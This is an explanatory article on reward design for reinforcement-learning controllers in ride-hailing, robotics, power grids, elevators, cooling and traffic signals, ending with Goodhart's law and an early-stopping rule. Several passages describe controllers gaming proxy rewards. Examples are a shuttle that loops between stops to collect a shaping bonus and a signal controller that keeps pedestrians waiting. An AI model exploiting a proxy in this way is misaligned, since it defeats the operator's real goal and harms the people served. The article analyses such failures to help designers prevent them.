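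Tang and colleagues designed the winning reward themselves. Unlike the others, it has a penalty for late service that adjusts during training and a weight on pickup waits that changes with congestion. They did not test the two changes separately, so the improvement cannot be credited to the adjustable penalty alone.

### How an adaptive multiplier works

The adjustable penalty is an adaptive multiplier, a λ that rises while the controller is breaking the limit and falls while it is keeping it. Tang and colleagues update it with the rule

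λ (new) = max(0, λ + ξ × (g − α))

Here *g* is the share of matches or pickups that are late, α is the tolerance, set at 5%, and ξ is a small step size. The program measures *g* and subtracts α, so the difference is positive if the late share is above the tolerance and negative if it is below. The program multiplies this difference by ξ and adds the result to λ. If λ would fall below zero, the program sets it to zero, because a negative penalty would reward lateness.

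In the example with the 5% target, suppose the company updates λ once a day, ξ is 1 and the controller adapts at once. At first λ is 0 and every request is late, so λ rises by 0.95 a day. After four days it is 3.8 and only peak requests are late. λ then rises by 0.15 a day until it reaches 8, about a month after the start. From then on, it rises by 0.15 on one day and falls by 0.05 on each of the next three. Peak requests are late on one day in four, so on average 5% of all requests are late.

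The company never had to calculate the right price, and the rule would adjust it if peak costs rose. But the 5% is an average over time. If the company stops training and keeps its current policy, either 20% of requests or none will be late from then on.

Tang and colleagues list conditions for λ to settle. Some policy must be able to keep within the tolerance, a higher λ must lead to fewer violations, and the step size ξ must not be too large. If ξ is too large, λ may swing back and forth. The safe size for ξ depends on how strongly violations respond to λ, which the designer does not know in advance. In the training run that Tang and colleagues plotted, λ rose from near zero and then stayed in a narrow band.

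Someone must still choose the limit and its tolerance, and an adaptive multiplier does not correct flaws in those choices. Tang and colleagues give no figure for the delay that makes a request late, although the meaning of the 5% depends on it. With 170,000 trips a day, a 5% tolerance allows 8,500 late ones, and because the share is citywide, they could all be in the same outlying district. Like the 60-second elevator measure, a count of late requests ignores how late each one is.

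Changing the tolerance had little effect on the waits. Matching took 188 seconds and pickup 538 with a tolerance of 2.5%, 181 and 524 with 5%, and 193 and 531 with 7.5%. Tang and colleagues conclude that operators can choose the tolerance to suit their service agreements. However, both waits got longer when the tolerance went from 5% to 7.5%. Loosening a limit cannot make the best achievable result worse, so the differences are probably noise from training. The comparison also leaves out the share of late requests, which the tolerance is meant to control.

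### Constrained training in robotics

Fixed penalties had caused similar trouble in robotics years earlier. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) moved the limit from the reward into a separate constraint. The controller must maximise its expected return while keeping the expected total of a violation score at or below a limit *d*. Because the limit applies to an expected total, a policy can meet it and still have some very bad runs.

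Achiam and colleagues compared their method with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 in a task where a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty of 1, the robot earned a high reward but committed a huge number of violations. With a penalty of 5, it avoided violations but never learned to earn any reward. A workable value, if there was one, lay between 1 and 5, so a designer who tried 1, 10 and 100 would have missed it.

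Achiam and colleagues also tested an adaptive multiplier with the same kind of update rule as in the ride-hailing study. The final policy usually kept within the limit, but violations often went too high or too low during training. In the circle task, violations stayed near the limit until about the 350th round of training, when the robot learned to run. Running required a much higher λ, and λ took time to reach it. Starting with λ at 1,000 kept a simpler simulated robot within its limits but could greatly reduce its return.

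Achiam and colleagues' own method recalculates the multiplier at each update and restricts how far the policy can change. It held violations close to the limit for most of training. This is a large advantage when a robot learns in a real factory, where each violation may hurt someone, but a smaller one when an operator trains a controller in a simulator and deploys only the final policy. The method's mathematical guarantee is also loose, because the overshoot it permits grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

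### Adding a penalty or replacing the cost

Power grids offer another way to combine costs and limits. In the optimal power flow problem, an operator sets the output of generators so that the grid runs as cheaply as possible without overloading lines or letting voltages leave their permitted range. Wolgast and Nieße (2024), in *Learning the Optimal Power Flow*, compared two forms of reward for it. The "summation" reward is the usual one, minus the cost and minus a penalty for each violation. The "replacement" reward counts the cost only if the grid is within all its limits:

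reward = k − cost, if the controller breaks no limit
reward = −penalty, if it breaks any

The constant *k* is meant to make every permitted solution score higher than every forbidden one, so that the controller can't trade violations for lower cost. But the designer now has to choose *k* instead of λ. In the example with the 5% target, suppose the penalty for a late request is 1. If *k* is 8, an on-time response at peak scores 0 and a late one scores −1, so the controller is never late. If *k* is 4, which is the average cost when all requests are on time, an on-time response at peak scores −4, which is worse than the −1 for a late one. The controller then prefers to be late at peak, which the reward was supposed to prevent.

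Wolgast and Nieße estimated *k* from 1,000 random actions, using either the worst cost or the mean. They tested each reward on two simulated grids and trained every version ten times. For the summation reward, they tried a standard penalty (500 on the smaller grid, 10,000 on the larger) and one ten times as high. They counted only solutions within the limits when measuring how close each controller came to the lowest possible cost, so a controller could not appear less costly by breaking them.

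On both grids, the standard penalty came closest to the lowest cost but led to the most limit violations. The other results depended on the grid. On the smaller grid, which has 59 connection points and five generators, random actions that cost less also tended to cause fewer violations. The summation reward with the tenfold penalty did better there on both cost and limits than the replacement reward with the mean *k*.

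On the larger grid, with 372 connection points and 42 generators, cheaper actions tended to cause more violations. Violations were about equally rare with the same two rewards, occurring in 0.126% of test cases with the tenfold penalty and 0.097% with replacement, but replacement came much closer to the lowest cost. Setting *k* from the worst cost gave the fewest violations in most runs, but also the highest costs. In two of the ten runs on the larger grid, it left 26% and 69% of solutions outside the limits.

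Wolgast and Nieße recommend trying both forms, starting with summation. Replacement suits a grid where cost and safety conflict. Summation is better if the operator can tolerate small violations, because replacement removes the whole cost term for any violation, whether a voltage slightly above its range or a serious overload. Wolgast and Nieße leave open whether a controller should learn limits through penalties at all.

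### Constrained methods on operations problems

Constrained methods have had mixed success on scheduling and planning. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) introduces nine simulated operations problems and tests eight algorithms that handle limits separately from the reward. It counts a problem as solved to "reasonable optimality" if at least one algorithm came within 35% of the best possible reward with a violation score below 25. By that lenient standard, the algorithms solved five of the eight cases in the main comparison: managing supply chain stock, two versions of maintenance scheduling, choosing which power stations to run, and operating batteries on a grid.

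The other three cases were blending materials to a required quality and two versions of scheduling a chemical plant. In these, a small change in an action can make a plan impossible, for example by assigning a task to equipment that is already in use. The effects of a bad decision may also appear several periods later. Ramanujam and colleagues say that these abrupt changes make training unstable and the multipliers noisy. When the problems have no random events, a conventional optimisation program can solve them exactly and keep within every limit, so an operator with such a problem may not need a learned controller.

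The methods also ranked differently than in robotics. An algorithm with an adaptive multiplier and restricted policy changes kept violations within the budget in five cases and gave the best overall compromise in three. Achiam and colleagues' method stayed within the budget in four cases and was never the best. This is only one set of problems, but it suggests the robotics results do not carry over directly to operations.

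Separate limits do not remove all the fixed weights either. In the power station and battery problems, the reward includes a penalty for unmet electricity demand, so the controller can allow a blackout if that saves enough fuel. In a related problem about where to build power stations, unmet demand counts as a violation instead. The violation score can also combine different kinds of violation. In the chemical plant problems, it adds penalties for exceeding stock limits to penalties for impossible uses of equipment, so the designer still has to decide how to weight them against each other.

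### An elevator reward, term by term

Many rewards contain several weights with no limit attached, and a designer can check them by converting them all to one unit. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025), in *Novel RL Approach for Efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, trained a controller in a simulation of six elevators in a 15-floor university building in Amsterdam. When someone presses a call button, the controller decides which elevators to send. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so a penalty of 0.01 per step for each passenger equals 0.1 points per passenger-second. Dividing the other weights by 0.1 converts them to seconds of one passenger's time.

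| Term | Weight | In passenger-seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger waiting or riding | −0.01 per step | 1 per second |
| Elevator moving | −0.01 per step | 1 per second |
| Passenger boards | +2 | 20 |
| Passenger arrives | +2 | 20 |
| Elevator stops for a call but is full | −10 | 100 |
| Controller sends no elevator | −100 | 1,000 |

Only the first weight has a direct operational meaning. It applies to passengers' total time in the system, which counts waiting and riding equally, whereas the 2026 bus-holding reward counts waiting double. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet say they balanced the rewards by hand.

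The movement penalty is meant to save energy, but it is based on time in motion, so an empty elevator going down receives the same penalty as a full one going up. The weight makes one second of movement count as much as one second of a passenger's time. If an hour of that time is worth €10 and electricity costs €0.25 per kilowatt-hour, this weight would be right for an elevator that uses 40 kilowatts while moving. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet do not give such a calculation. Their controller cut travel time by about 2 seconds per passenger, or 10%, compared with a conventional rule, but used more energy. Whether this is better for the building's owner depends on how much the passengers' time is worth relative to the energy. They point out that the owner could change the weights but would then have to retrain the controller, although other training methods produce policies that can be adjusted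 afterwards.

The bonuses for boarding and arriving are reward shaping, which gives the controller earlier feedback on its decisions. Every completed trip earns the same 4 points, so among policies that deliver everyone, the bonuses can affect the ranking only through discounting, which slightly favours earlier boarding and arrival.

The penalty for a full elevator overlaps with the first term, which already counts the time that passengers left behind spend waiting. The additional 100 passenger-seconds don't correspond to any stated harm. The penalty for sending no elevator represents a rule that nobody would ever want to break. It applies only to a version of the controller that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each elevator, and that version still sometimes sent none. The other version chooses from a list of permitted combinations that always include at least one elevator, so it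 needed no penalty. It also performed much better.

### Energy against temperature

In cooling, the main trade-off is between electricity use and temperature. Mostakim, Batley and Saha (2026), in *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications*, trained controllers for a simulated two-room data centre with New York weather. Their reward subtracts 0.00005 points for each watt of power and 1 point for each degree Celsius outside the 18–27 °C range, with both penalties multiplied by 0.5.

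The two halves have no effect on the balance between energy and temperature, although they make the two look equally important. The other two numbers make one degree outside the band as bad as 20 kilowatts of power. The controller therefore earns a higher reward by letting a room run one degree too hot for an hour if this saves more than 20 kilowatt-hours, worth $2 at 10 cents each. Watts, degrees and the limits of the band have a clear meaning to an operator, but this exchange rate does not, because Mostakim and colleagues do not relate it to an electricity price or to the risk of damaging servers.

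The printed formula also doesn't match the text. It adds the distances to the two ends of the band, |T − 27| + |T − 18|. Inside the band this sum is always 9, although the text gives the penalty there as zero. Outside the band the sum rises by 2 for every degree, so a programmer who copied the formula would penalize each degree as much as 40 kilowatts instead of 20.

Mostakim and colleagues used this reward to compare two types of neural network as controllers. In August, their own network used 1.3% more power than the standard one, but the temperature was above the 27 °C limit only 0.18% of the time, compared with 2.15%. An operator would need to know how harmful overheating is to judge whether the extra power was worthwhile. In September, both controllers exceeded the limit more often, 7.2% and 8.9% of the time. When a reward only penalizes overheating, a controller can still score well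 while exceeding the limit if the power savings outweigh the penalty.

*Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simulated data centre with Chicago's weather and a narrower temperature band, from 20 to 26 °C. It divides power and the temperature deviation each by a scaling constant, then multiplies power by 1 and the temperature deviation by 0.005. If the constants are the largest values expected, the penalty for full power is 200 times the penalty for the largest temperature deviation. An operator would need both constants to work out how many watts carry the same penalty as one degree of deviation.

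Their other test is a simulated office in Hebei, China, with a fan in each of seven zones. The reward subtracts discomfort, 20 times the energy term, and a penalty for changing fan speeds. Discomfort is the predicted percentage of people dissatisfied with the temperature, averaged over everyone present, while power is the total for the whole building. Each person's comfort therefore counts for less against energy as more people arrive. One person alone in the office has as much influence on the balance as 30 people together when it is full.

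Yang and colleagues penalize fan changes because frequent switching wears out equipment. In one version, the penalty subtracts 3 points for each setting by which a fan's speed changes. They do not derive this weight from repair costs or the expected life of a fan. The penalty cut the measure of switching by 69% for their own controller, with hardly any change in energy use or comfort. The other nine controllers in the comparison all used 3% to 9% more energy with the penalty than without it, and discomfort rose for eight of them. The building's owner would need to know the cost of the wear to decide whether smoother operation was worth the extra electricity.

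## Can a proxy train a better policy than the operator's own metric?

An operator who distrusts hand-picked weights could reward the controller with the metric that will be used to judge it, which closes one gap between the reward and the objective. The resulting controller is not always the best by that metric. At a simulated junction in Greater Manchester, a controller rewarded for reducing stopped time kept drivers waiting longer than controllers rewarded for short queues or high speeds.

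### The Manchester comparison

*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) used a model of a real four-arm junction, calibrated with three and a half months of traffic data. The controller received only what the junction's sensors could supply: which lights were green and which parts of the lanes had been occupied over the previous 12 seconds. It could give a green to either the main road or the side roads. After a minimum green time, it decided every 0.6 seconds whether to extend the green or change the lights.

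The team varied only the reward, keeping the learning algorithm and its inputs the same. The rewards fell into five families, based on queue length, stopped time, time lost (which also counts driving below the maximum speed), average speed and throughput. Some variants used the change since the last decision, and others adjusted for an estimate of demand. The team trained ten controllers with each reward and tested each controller in 300 scenarios, 100 at each of three demand levels. The middle level was about the junction's observed peak, and the highest was slightly more than the junction could serve.

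The table gives the average time in seconds that vehicles spent stationary. The last two rows are hand-written rules.

| Reward or rule | 1,714 vehicles an hour | 2,117 vehicles an hour | 2,400 vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, adjusted for demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Average speed | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Time lost | 6.8 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Stopped time, adjusted for demand | 6.7 | 9.6 | 17.7 |
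| Change in queue length | 6.5 | 9.0 | 18.9 |
| Change in time lost | 8.3 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Stopped time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Change in stopped time | 7.2 | 16.6 | 29.2 |
| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Longest queue first | 6.3 | 9.5 | 21.3 |
| Vehicle-actuated signals | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

In light traffic, most of the rewards gave similar results. At the highest demand, the controller trained on stopped time left vehicles stationary for 11 seconds longer than the one trained on average speed, and it barely beat a type of vehicle-actuated rule common in Britain.

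For each reward, the team trained ten controllers and reported only the one with the best waiting time. The average-speed result therefore depends partly on the operator's metric, though an operator with a simulator can select a controller the same way. But the figures do not show how often each reward succeeds, and a single lucky run could explain the gap between 15.0 and 16.2 seconds. Luck is a less likely explanation for the gap of 11 seconds, although that also rests on one controller per reward.

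### Why stopped time made a poor reward

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest two reasons. Stopped time carries information from earlier moments, whereas queue length and speed describe the junction at one instant, which suits the learning method better. Stopped time also ignores cars that crawl forward in congestion. The results at the highest demand allow a rough check of both:

| | Ignores crawling cars | Counts crawling cars |
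|---|---|---|
| Measured at one instant | Queue length: 16.2 s | Average speed: 15.0 s |
| Added up since the last decision | Stopped time: 26.3 s | Time lost: 15.8 s |

Queue length ignores crawling cars and time lost accumulates, yet both rewards worked well, so neither property alone was enough to ruin training. Stopped time has both properties, and the combination may have ruined training.

Heavy discounting is another possible explanation. The discount factor was 0.8 per decision, so while the controller is extending a green, a penalty loses half its weight in just under two seconds and about 98% in ten. Few of the benefits of clearing a queue arrive that soon. This discount factor applied to every reward in the study, but it may not have affected them all equally, because changing the lights takes longer than extending a green and still counts as one decision.

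Suppose ten cars stand at a red light for ten seconds. If the controller keeps extending the other road's green, it makes about 17 decisions in that time, and the discounted penalty comes to 29 car-seconds. If it changes the lights and makes its next decision ten seconds later, it receives the full penalty of 100 car-seconds at once. The same wait counts more than three times as much, which discourages changing the lights. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton, 2020), a follow-up at the same junction, points out that phase length affects most rewards in this way, but not average speed. However, time lost still did well despite having the same bias as stopped time.

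The demand-adjusted reward provides the best evidence that learning was at fault. Dividing stopped time by estimated demand cut the wait from 26.3 to 17.7 seconds. In steady traffic, this divides every reward by roughly the same number, so it cannot change which policy is best. It probably made learning easier, because one neural network had to estimate values for both quiet and overloaded traffic, and the division brings those values closer together.

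A later experiment repeats part of the pattern. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* used a discount factor of 0.99 and averaged three training runs per reward. Penalising waiting time led to a reported wait of 320 seconds, compared with 9.3 for queue length and 16.7 for the paper's own reward, which equals average speed when all vehicles have the same mass. A waiting-time reward can therefore fail even without short discounting. But rewarding the change in waiting time gave the shortest wait, 4.4 seconds, although the equivalent reward had been among the worst in Manchester. The junction, traffic and signal rules also differed, so this is not a strict replication.

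### When queue length is equivalent to travel time

A proxy can also be the objective in different units. Little's law, a result from queueing theory, states that

average number waiting = arrival rate × average wait

If ten cars are waiting on average and one arrives every two seconds, the average wait is 20 seconds. For a fixed arrival rate, shortening the average queue shortens the average wait by the same proportion.

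Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, prove a version of this for a fixed group of N cars, without naming the law. The first car arrives at time 0 and the last one leaves at time τ. The queue counts for each second add up to the cars' total waiting time, τ × q̄, where q̄ is the average queue. Each car also needs a time l/μ to drive the length l of the road at its free speed μ. The average travel time is therefore

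T̄ = τq̄/N + l/μ

The controller cannot change l/μ, so reducing the total queue count reduces travel time.

The proof assumes that γ is 1, that the count covers every queue the controller affects, that every car is either stationary or moving at full speed, and that all N cars get through. If τ varies between policies, the right measure is the sum of the queue counts rather than their average.

The requirement that every car gets through matters a great deal in practice. In the 2026 experiment, the waiting-time controller had the lowest average travel time, 22.6 seconds, but it let only 381 cars through, while the average-speed controller let 664 through. The waiting-time controller's average queue was 79.8 cars. Over a 1,000-second run, that is 79,800 car-seconds of waiting, or 209 seconds for each car that got through. Cars that the travel-time figure left out must have done most of the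 waiting.

Kanis, Samson and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Basics*, used the queue-length reward for five simulated junctions in Hangzhou. They describe its link to travel time as approximate because it neglects changes in speed. Queues and travel times fell together in their training runs, but a suitable reward did not guarantee a good policy. In Zheng and colleagues' design, the controller received the number of cars in each lane but could not distinguish waiting cars from approaching ones. On unseen traffic at one junction, travel time averaged 842 seconds with this design. It averaged 107 seconds with a controller that had the same reward but could also distinguish the two groups and received the distance of the approaching cars.

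### Mixing measures that usually agree

Zhang and colleagues found five studies that combined queue length with waiting time in the reward, making this the second most common kind of reward in their review. Both measures tend to rise and fall with travel time, but Zheng and colleagues found that different weightings of the two produced very different travel times.

Two measures can both show that traffic is bad but favour different signal choices. Suppose one car has waited 90 seconds on a side street and eight cars have each waited 5 seconds on the main road. A queue-length reward counts every car equally, so it favours giving the main road the green. A reward based on the total wait so far weights each car by its waiting time, so it favours the side street, by 90 car-seconds to 40.

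In a separate test with uniform traffic, Zheng and colleagues selected the weights by cross-validation, which compares settings on data held back from training. Travel time was 31.7 seconds with queue length alone. It was 33.5 seconds when they added the number of vehicles, 34.9 when they added waiting time and 40.0 when they added delay. Delay alone gave 105.6 seconds, more than three times the travel time with queue length alone, although delay is closer in meaning to travel time.

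### Adding a reward without changing the best policy

Designers often add terms to help a controller learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of reward shaping that never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward whenever the system moves from s to s′:

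F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof takes a few lines. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every later term, so these terms cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, the final state's potential must also be zero. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

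An arbitrary bonus has no such protection. Suppose a shuttle bus starts at stop A and can drive to stop B, then from B to the terminal, where it earns 10 points. To encourage progress, the designer adds 2 points each time the bus drives from A to B. With γ at 0.95, going straight to the terminal is worth 2 + 0.95 × 10 = 11.5 points. Driving back and forth between A and B forever earns 2 points every second move, for a total discounted value of 2/(1 − 0.95²) = 20.5 points, so the best policy never takes the passengers to the terminal.

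With potentials of 0 at A, 2 at B and 0 at the terminal, the bus gains 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points for driving to B and loses 2 for driving back. After discounting, the loop earns 1.9 − 0.95 × 2 = 0. Going to the terminal is worth 1.9 + 0.95 × (10 − 2) = 9.5 points, the same as without shaping.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Sometimes the designer does know more. For instance, the boarding and arrival bonuses in the Amsterdam elevator study cannot create such a loop if each passenger boards and arrives only once. *Adaptive Transit Signal Priority based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Connected Vehicles* (2024) added large penalties for long side-street queues and for ending a green light while cars were still queuing for it. The penalties made learning much faster and barely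 changed the final model. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have also relied on shaping without the guarantee.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on learning as starting with different value estimates. The potential acts as an initial guess about which states are good, and experience can correct it.

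The same cancellation explains something about the rewards based on change. Let w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on be the waiting time measured after each decision. If the reward is the previous figure minus the new one, the return is

w₀ − (1 − γ)(w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …)

A policy trained on a plain waiting-time penalty would minimise the total in brackets, so the two rewards rank all policies identically, apart from an effect at the end of a run. Yet in the 2026 experiment one led to waits of 4.4 seconds and the other to waits of 320 seconds, so nearly all of the difference must come from how well the algorithm learned. With γ at 0.99, the change-based reward makes the part of the return that depends on the policy 100 times smaller, which may suit a neural network better. But in Manchester, where γ was 0.8, all three change-based rewards did worse at high demand than the plain versions.

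### Several junctions learning together

Average speed was the most successful reward at the Manchester junction but one of the least successful in a network of junctions. In *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Koohy, Stein and colleagues gave each signalled junction in a simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany, its own learning controller. They compared 11 rewards with MOVA, a signal system widely used in Britain, and averaged 20 runs for each. The table shows the mean wait per vehicle in seconds for some of them.

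| Reward or system | Normal traffic | 1.5 times normal |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time, divided by the longest wait | 29 | 174 |
| Waiting time | 34 | 186 |
| Longest wait × queue length | 41 | 118 |
| Queue length | 67 | 320 |
| MOVA | 163 | 220 |
| Average speed | 1,282 | 1,380 |

The average-speed figures may even be too favourable, because the simulator leaves out cars that have not arrived by the end of a run.

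Koohy and colleagues suspect that the controllers disrupted one another's learning. Each junction's traffic depends on the signals upstream, whose policies are changing at the same time. When speeds fall, a controller may be unable to separate the effect of its own decision from that of a neighbour's. Average speed also has a weakness in heavy congestion. Once every car has stopped, the average is zero whether ten cars are queuing or fifty, so the controller receives no further penalty as the queue grows.

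Policies trained to reduce queue length worked in normal traffic but did worse than MOVA in heavy traffic. Koohy and colleagues attribute this to the long waits that cars on quieter roads can face while the busiest direction keeps its green light. Including the longest wait in the reward counteracts this.

The neighbouring junctions may be only part of the reason for the reversal. The Ingolstadt controllers received vehicles' speeds and total waiting time, which the Manchester controller did not, and Koohy and colleagues reported averages, whereas the Manchester team reported the best of ten. Separate controllers with queue-length rewards can also do well. On four successive junctions in Los Angeles, Zheng and colleagues' method, which uses such controllers, had an average travel time of 127 seconds, compared with 375 for an earlier method with a more complicated reward and inputs.

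A single controller for the whole area avoids the problem of neighbouring controllers learning at the same time. Li, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained one to manage 25 simulated junctions, with a reward based on travel time and queues. Their reward used calculated rather than measured traffic flow, because measured flow fluctuates even when signal timings stay the same. Average travel time fell to 63% of its level under fixed signal timings. They did not compare this controller with separate ones.

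### Carbon dioxide as the objective

Cutting emissions is another aim that works poorly as a direct reward. In *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023) trained controllers to minimise CO2 at one simulated junction. The controller rewarded for low emissions improved only during its first simulated hour. A controller rewarded for average speed achieved lower emissions.

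Schumacher and colleagues look for two properties in a reward. A controller trained on it should come close to the best value of that reward any controller has achieved, and a higher reward should go with lower emissions. The emissions reward has the second property by definition, but controllers trained on it did not come close to the best value. A reward that penalised braking had the first property, but emissions tended to rise as it improved. This may be because a car stuck in a queue does not brake but keeps its engine running.

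Penalising queues and braking with equal weights produced the lowest emissions, even though neither penalty worked well alone. Combining queue length with speed worked only when the weight on queue length was close to zero. Schumacher and colleagues say they cannot yet predict from the individual measures which combinations will work.

In the 2026 experiment, too, the speed reward led to lower emissions, with 14.3 kilograms of CO2 per run compared with 16.8 for the queue-length reward and 28.4 for the waiting-time reward. In another test with mixed traffic, the speed reward gave heavy vehicles more weight because getting a truck moving again takes more fuel. Emissions were 12.5 kilograms, compared with 12.8 for a reward based on the change in waiting time, but this difference means little because the results varied by more than 5 kilograms either way.

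### Pedestrians at the same junction

The original Manchester comparison left out pedestrians. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton added them and a stage that stops all vehicles so people can cross, then tested 30 rewards. Most were weighted sums of a vehicle term and a pedestrian term. The table gives average waits in normal traffic.

| Reward or rule | Vehicles (s) | Pedestrians (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, equal weights | 6.4 | 850 |
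| Delay, 80% weight on pedestrians | 8.4 | 47 |
| Delay, 95% weight on pedestrians | 7.9 | 26 |
| Queue length, equal weights | 7.9 | 16 |
| Average speed and pedestrian waiting time | 7.6 | 16 |
| Vehicle-actuated signals | 10.6 | 38 |

With equal weights on delay, the controller made pedestrians wait 850 seconds at all three demand levels. If people arrive steadily during a 30-minute run and nobody ever crosses, the average wait by the end is about 900 seconds, so this controller almost never let them cross. It also had the shortest vehicle wait of all 30 controllers, so a city that judged them only by vehicle waiting time would have chosen it.

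More weight on pedestrians did not reliably help them. When the reward was throughput, raising their weight from 50% to 80% and then 95% lengthened their average wait from 24 to 52 and then 101 seconds. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton prefer speed and queue rewards partly because these worked without such tuning. (As printed, their speed formula adds the pedestrians' waiting time to the reward, which would encourage long waits. The short waits in the results suggest that the program subtracts it.)

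Even with equal weights, the queue reward may undercount pedestrians. The sensors report only whether anyone is waiting at a crossing, so a crowd may count the same as one person.

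## When does optimising a proxy harder make the true outcome worse?

Longer training or a stronger learning algorithm usually raises a controller's proxy reward. The true reward may keep rising too, or it may rise for a while and then fall. Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", predicts the fall. It goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in the 1970s. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives exams as an example. Students who know more normally get higher marks, but students who badly want high marks may cheat, which raises their marks without adding to their knowledge.

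Karwowski and colleagues use the geometry of policies to explain why and when optimising a proxy harder starts to make the true outcome worse in reinforcement learning. Goodhart's law alone does not explain this.

### Policies as shares of time

The explanation starts from the occupancy measure, which lists the share of time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action. The shares are discounted in the same way as rewards:

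η(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t)

The policy's average reward is the sum of each share times the reward for that combination, and it equals the expected return times 1 − γ. The return is therefore a linear function of the shares. For example, moving 1% of the time from a combination with a reward of 0 to one with a reward of 20 adds 0.2 to the average, whatever the policy does the rest of the time.

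The shares that policies can achieve form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. Each corner represents a deterministic policy, and the points in between represent policies that sometimes choose at random. The faces exist because no share can fall below zero.

With one state and three actions, the polytope is a triangle. Suppose a junction always has queues on both roads, and its controller can give a green light to the main road, the side road or neither. Each minute of green lets through 20 cars on the main road, each carrying only a driver, or 10 vehicles on the side road, which carry four people on average because some are buses. The proxy reward is the number of vehicles let through, and the true reward is the number of people in them.

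| Stage of training | Main green | Side green | All red | Vehicles a minute | People a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 10 | 20 |
| No all-red time left | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Fully trained | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The table follows the path of steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first, the controller replaces all-red time with green for the main road. This lets more vehicles and more people through, because nobody moves while every light is red. Once no all-red time is left, the controller is at an edge of the triangle and can let more vehicles through only by moving green time from the side road to the main road. Each minute moved lets through 10 more vehicles but 20 fewer people.

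Karwowski and colleagues measure the disagreement between two rewards as an angle. They treat each reward as a direction in the space of shares and ignore any part of it that no policy can affect. These parts are the potential-based terms that Ng and colleagues proved harmless. At an angle of zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. In the junction example, the angle is 60 degrees.

If the angle is below 90 degrees and training starts away from the faces, the true reward is certain to rise at first. It can fall only after the path has met a face and changed direction. A fall is more likely when the angle is wide or the path is long. Each bend turns the path further from the direction the proxy alone would give, so the proxy gains less per unit of distance. In the example, the gain drops from 14.1 vehicles per unit of distance to 7.1 at the edge. Practical training algorithms follow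 steepest ascent only roughly.

### How often the true reward fell

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in 30,400 simulated runs. The environments were small and artificial: grids, a cliff edge, branching trees and worlds with random transitions. For each one, they drew two rewards at random, used one as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then computed policies for each proxy at increasing levels of optimisation pressure, from nearly random to nearly optimal for that proxy.

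The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the runs. That percentage depends on the mixture of close and distant proxies tested. It also cannot be used to estimate the risk for a bus or a power grid, because designers do not draw their rewards at random.

The follow-up tests are more useful to an operator because they varied one property at a time. Wider angles went with larger falls, although the angle explained only about 8% of the variation. Falls were slightly larger when the discount factor gave more weight to the future. The number of states had no clear effect. Each additional action reduced the average fall by only about 0.0001, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of the true reward, although Karwowski and colleagues call this effect surprisingly significant. Having few states and actions therefore gives a controller no evident protection against these falls.

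### Stopping before the fall

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping training early. The designer chooses θ, the widest angle that could plausibly separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. Beyond that point, at least one reward within the angle θ of the proxy would start to fall.

At the junction, the steepest gain is 14.1. With θ at 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.87 × 14.1 = 12.2. The gain in the first stretch of training is above the threshold, but the gain in the second is only 7.1, so training stops with 26.7 people a minute getting through. A designer who thought the angle was at most 20 degrees would have set the threshold at 4.8 and continued training until throughput had fallen back to 20 people a minute.

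Caution can also reduce true reward. If the city did want to maximise vehicles, stopping at the edge would leave it with 16.7 a minute instead of 20. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of true reward was about 10% in the random worlds, 20% in the trees, 30% in one type of grid and 44% at the cliff edge. Losses varied widely between runs, and half the runs in the random worlds lost about 0.1% or less.

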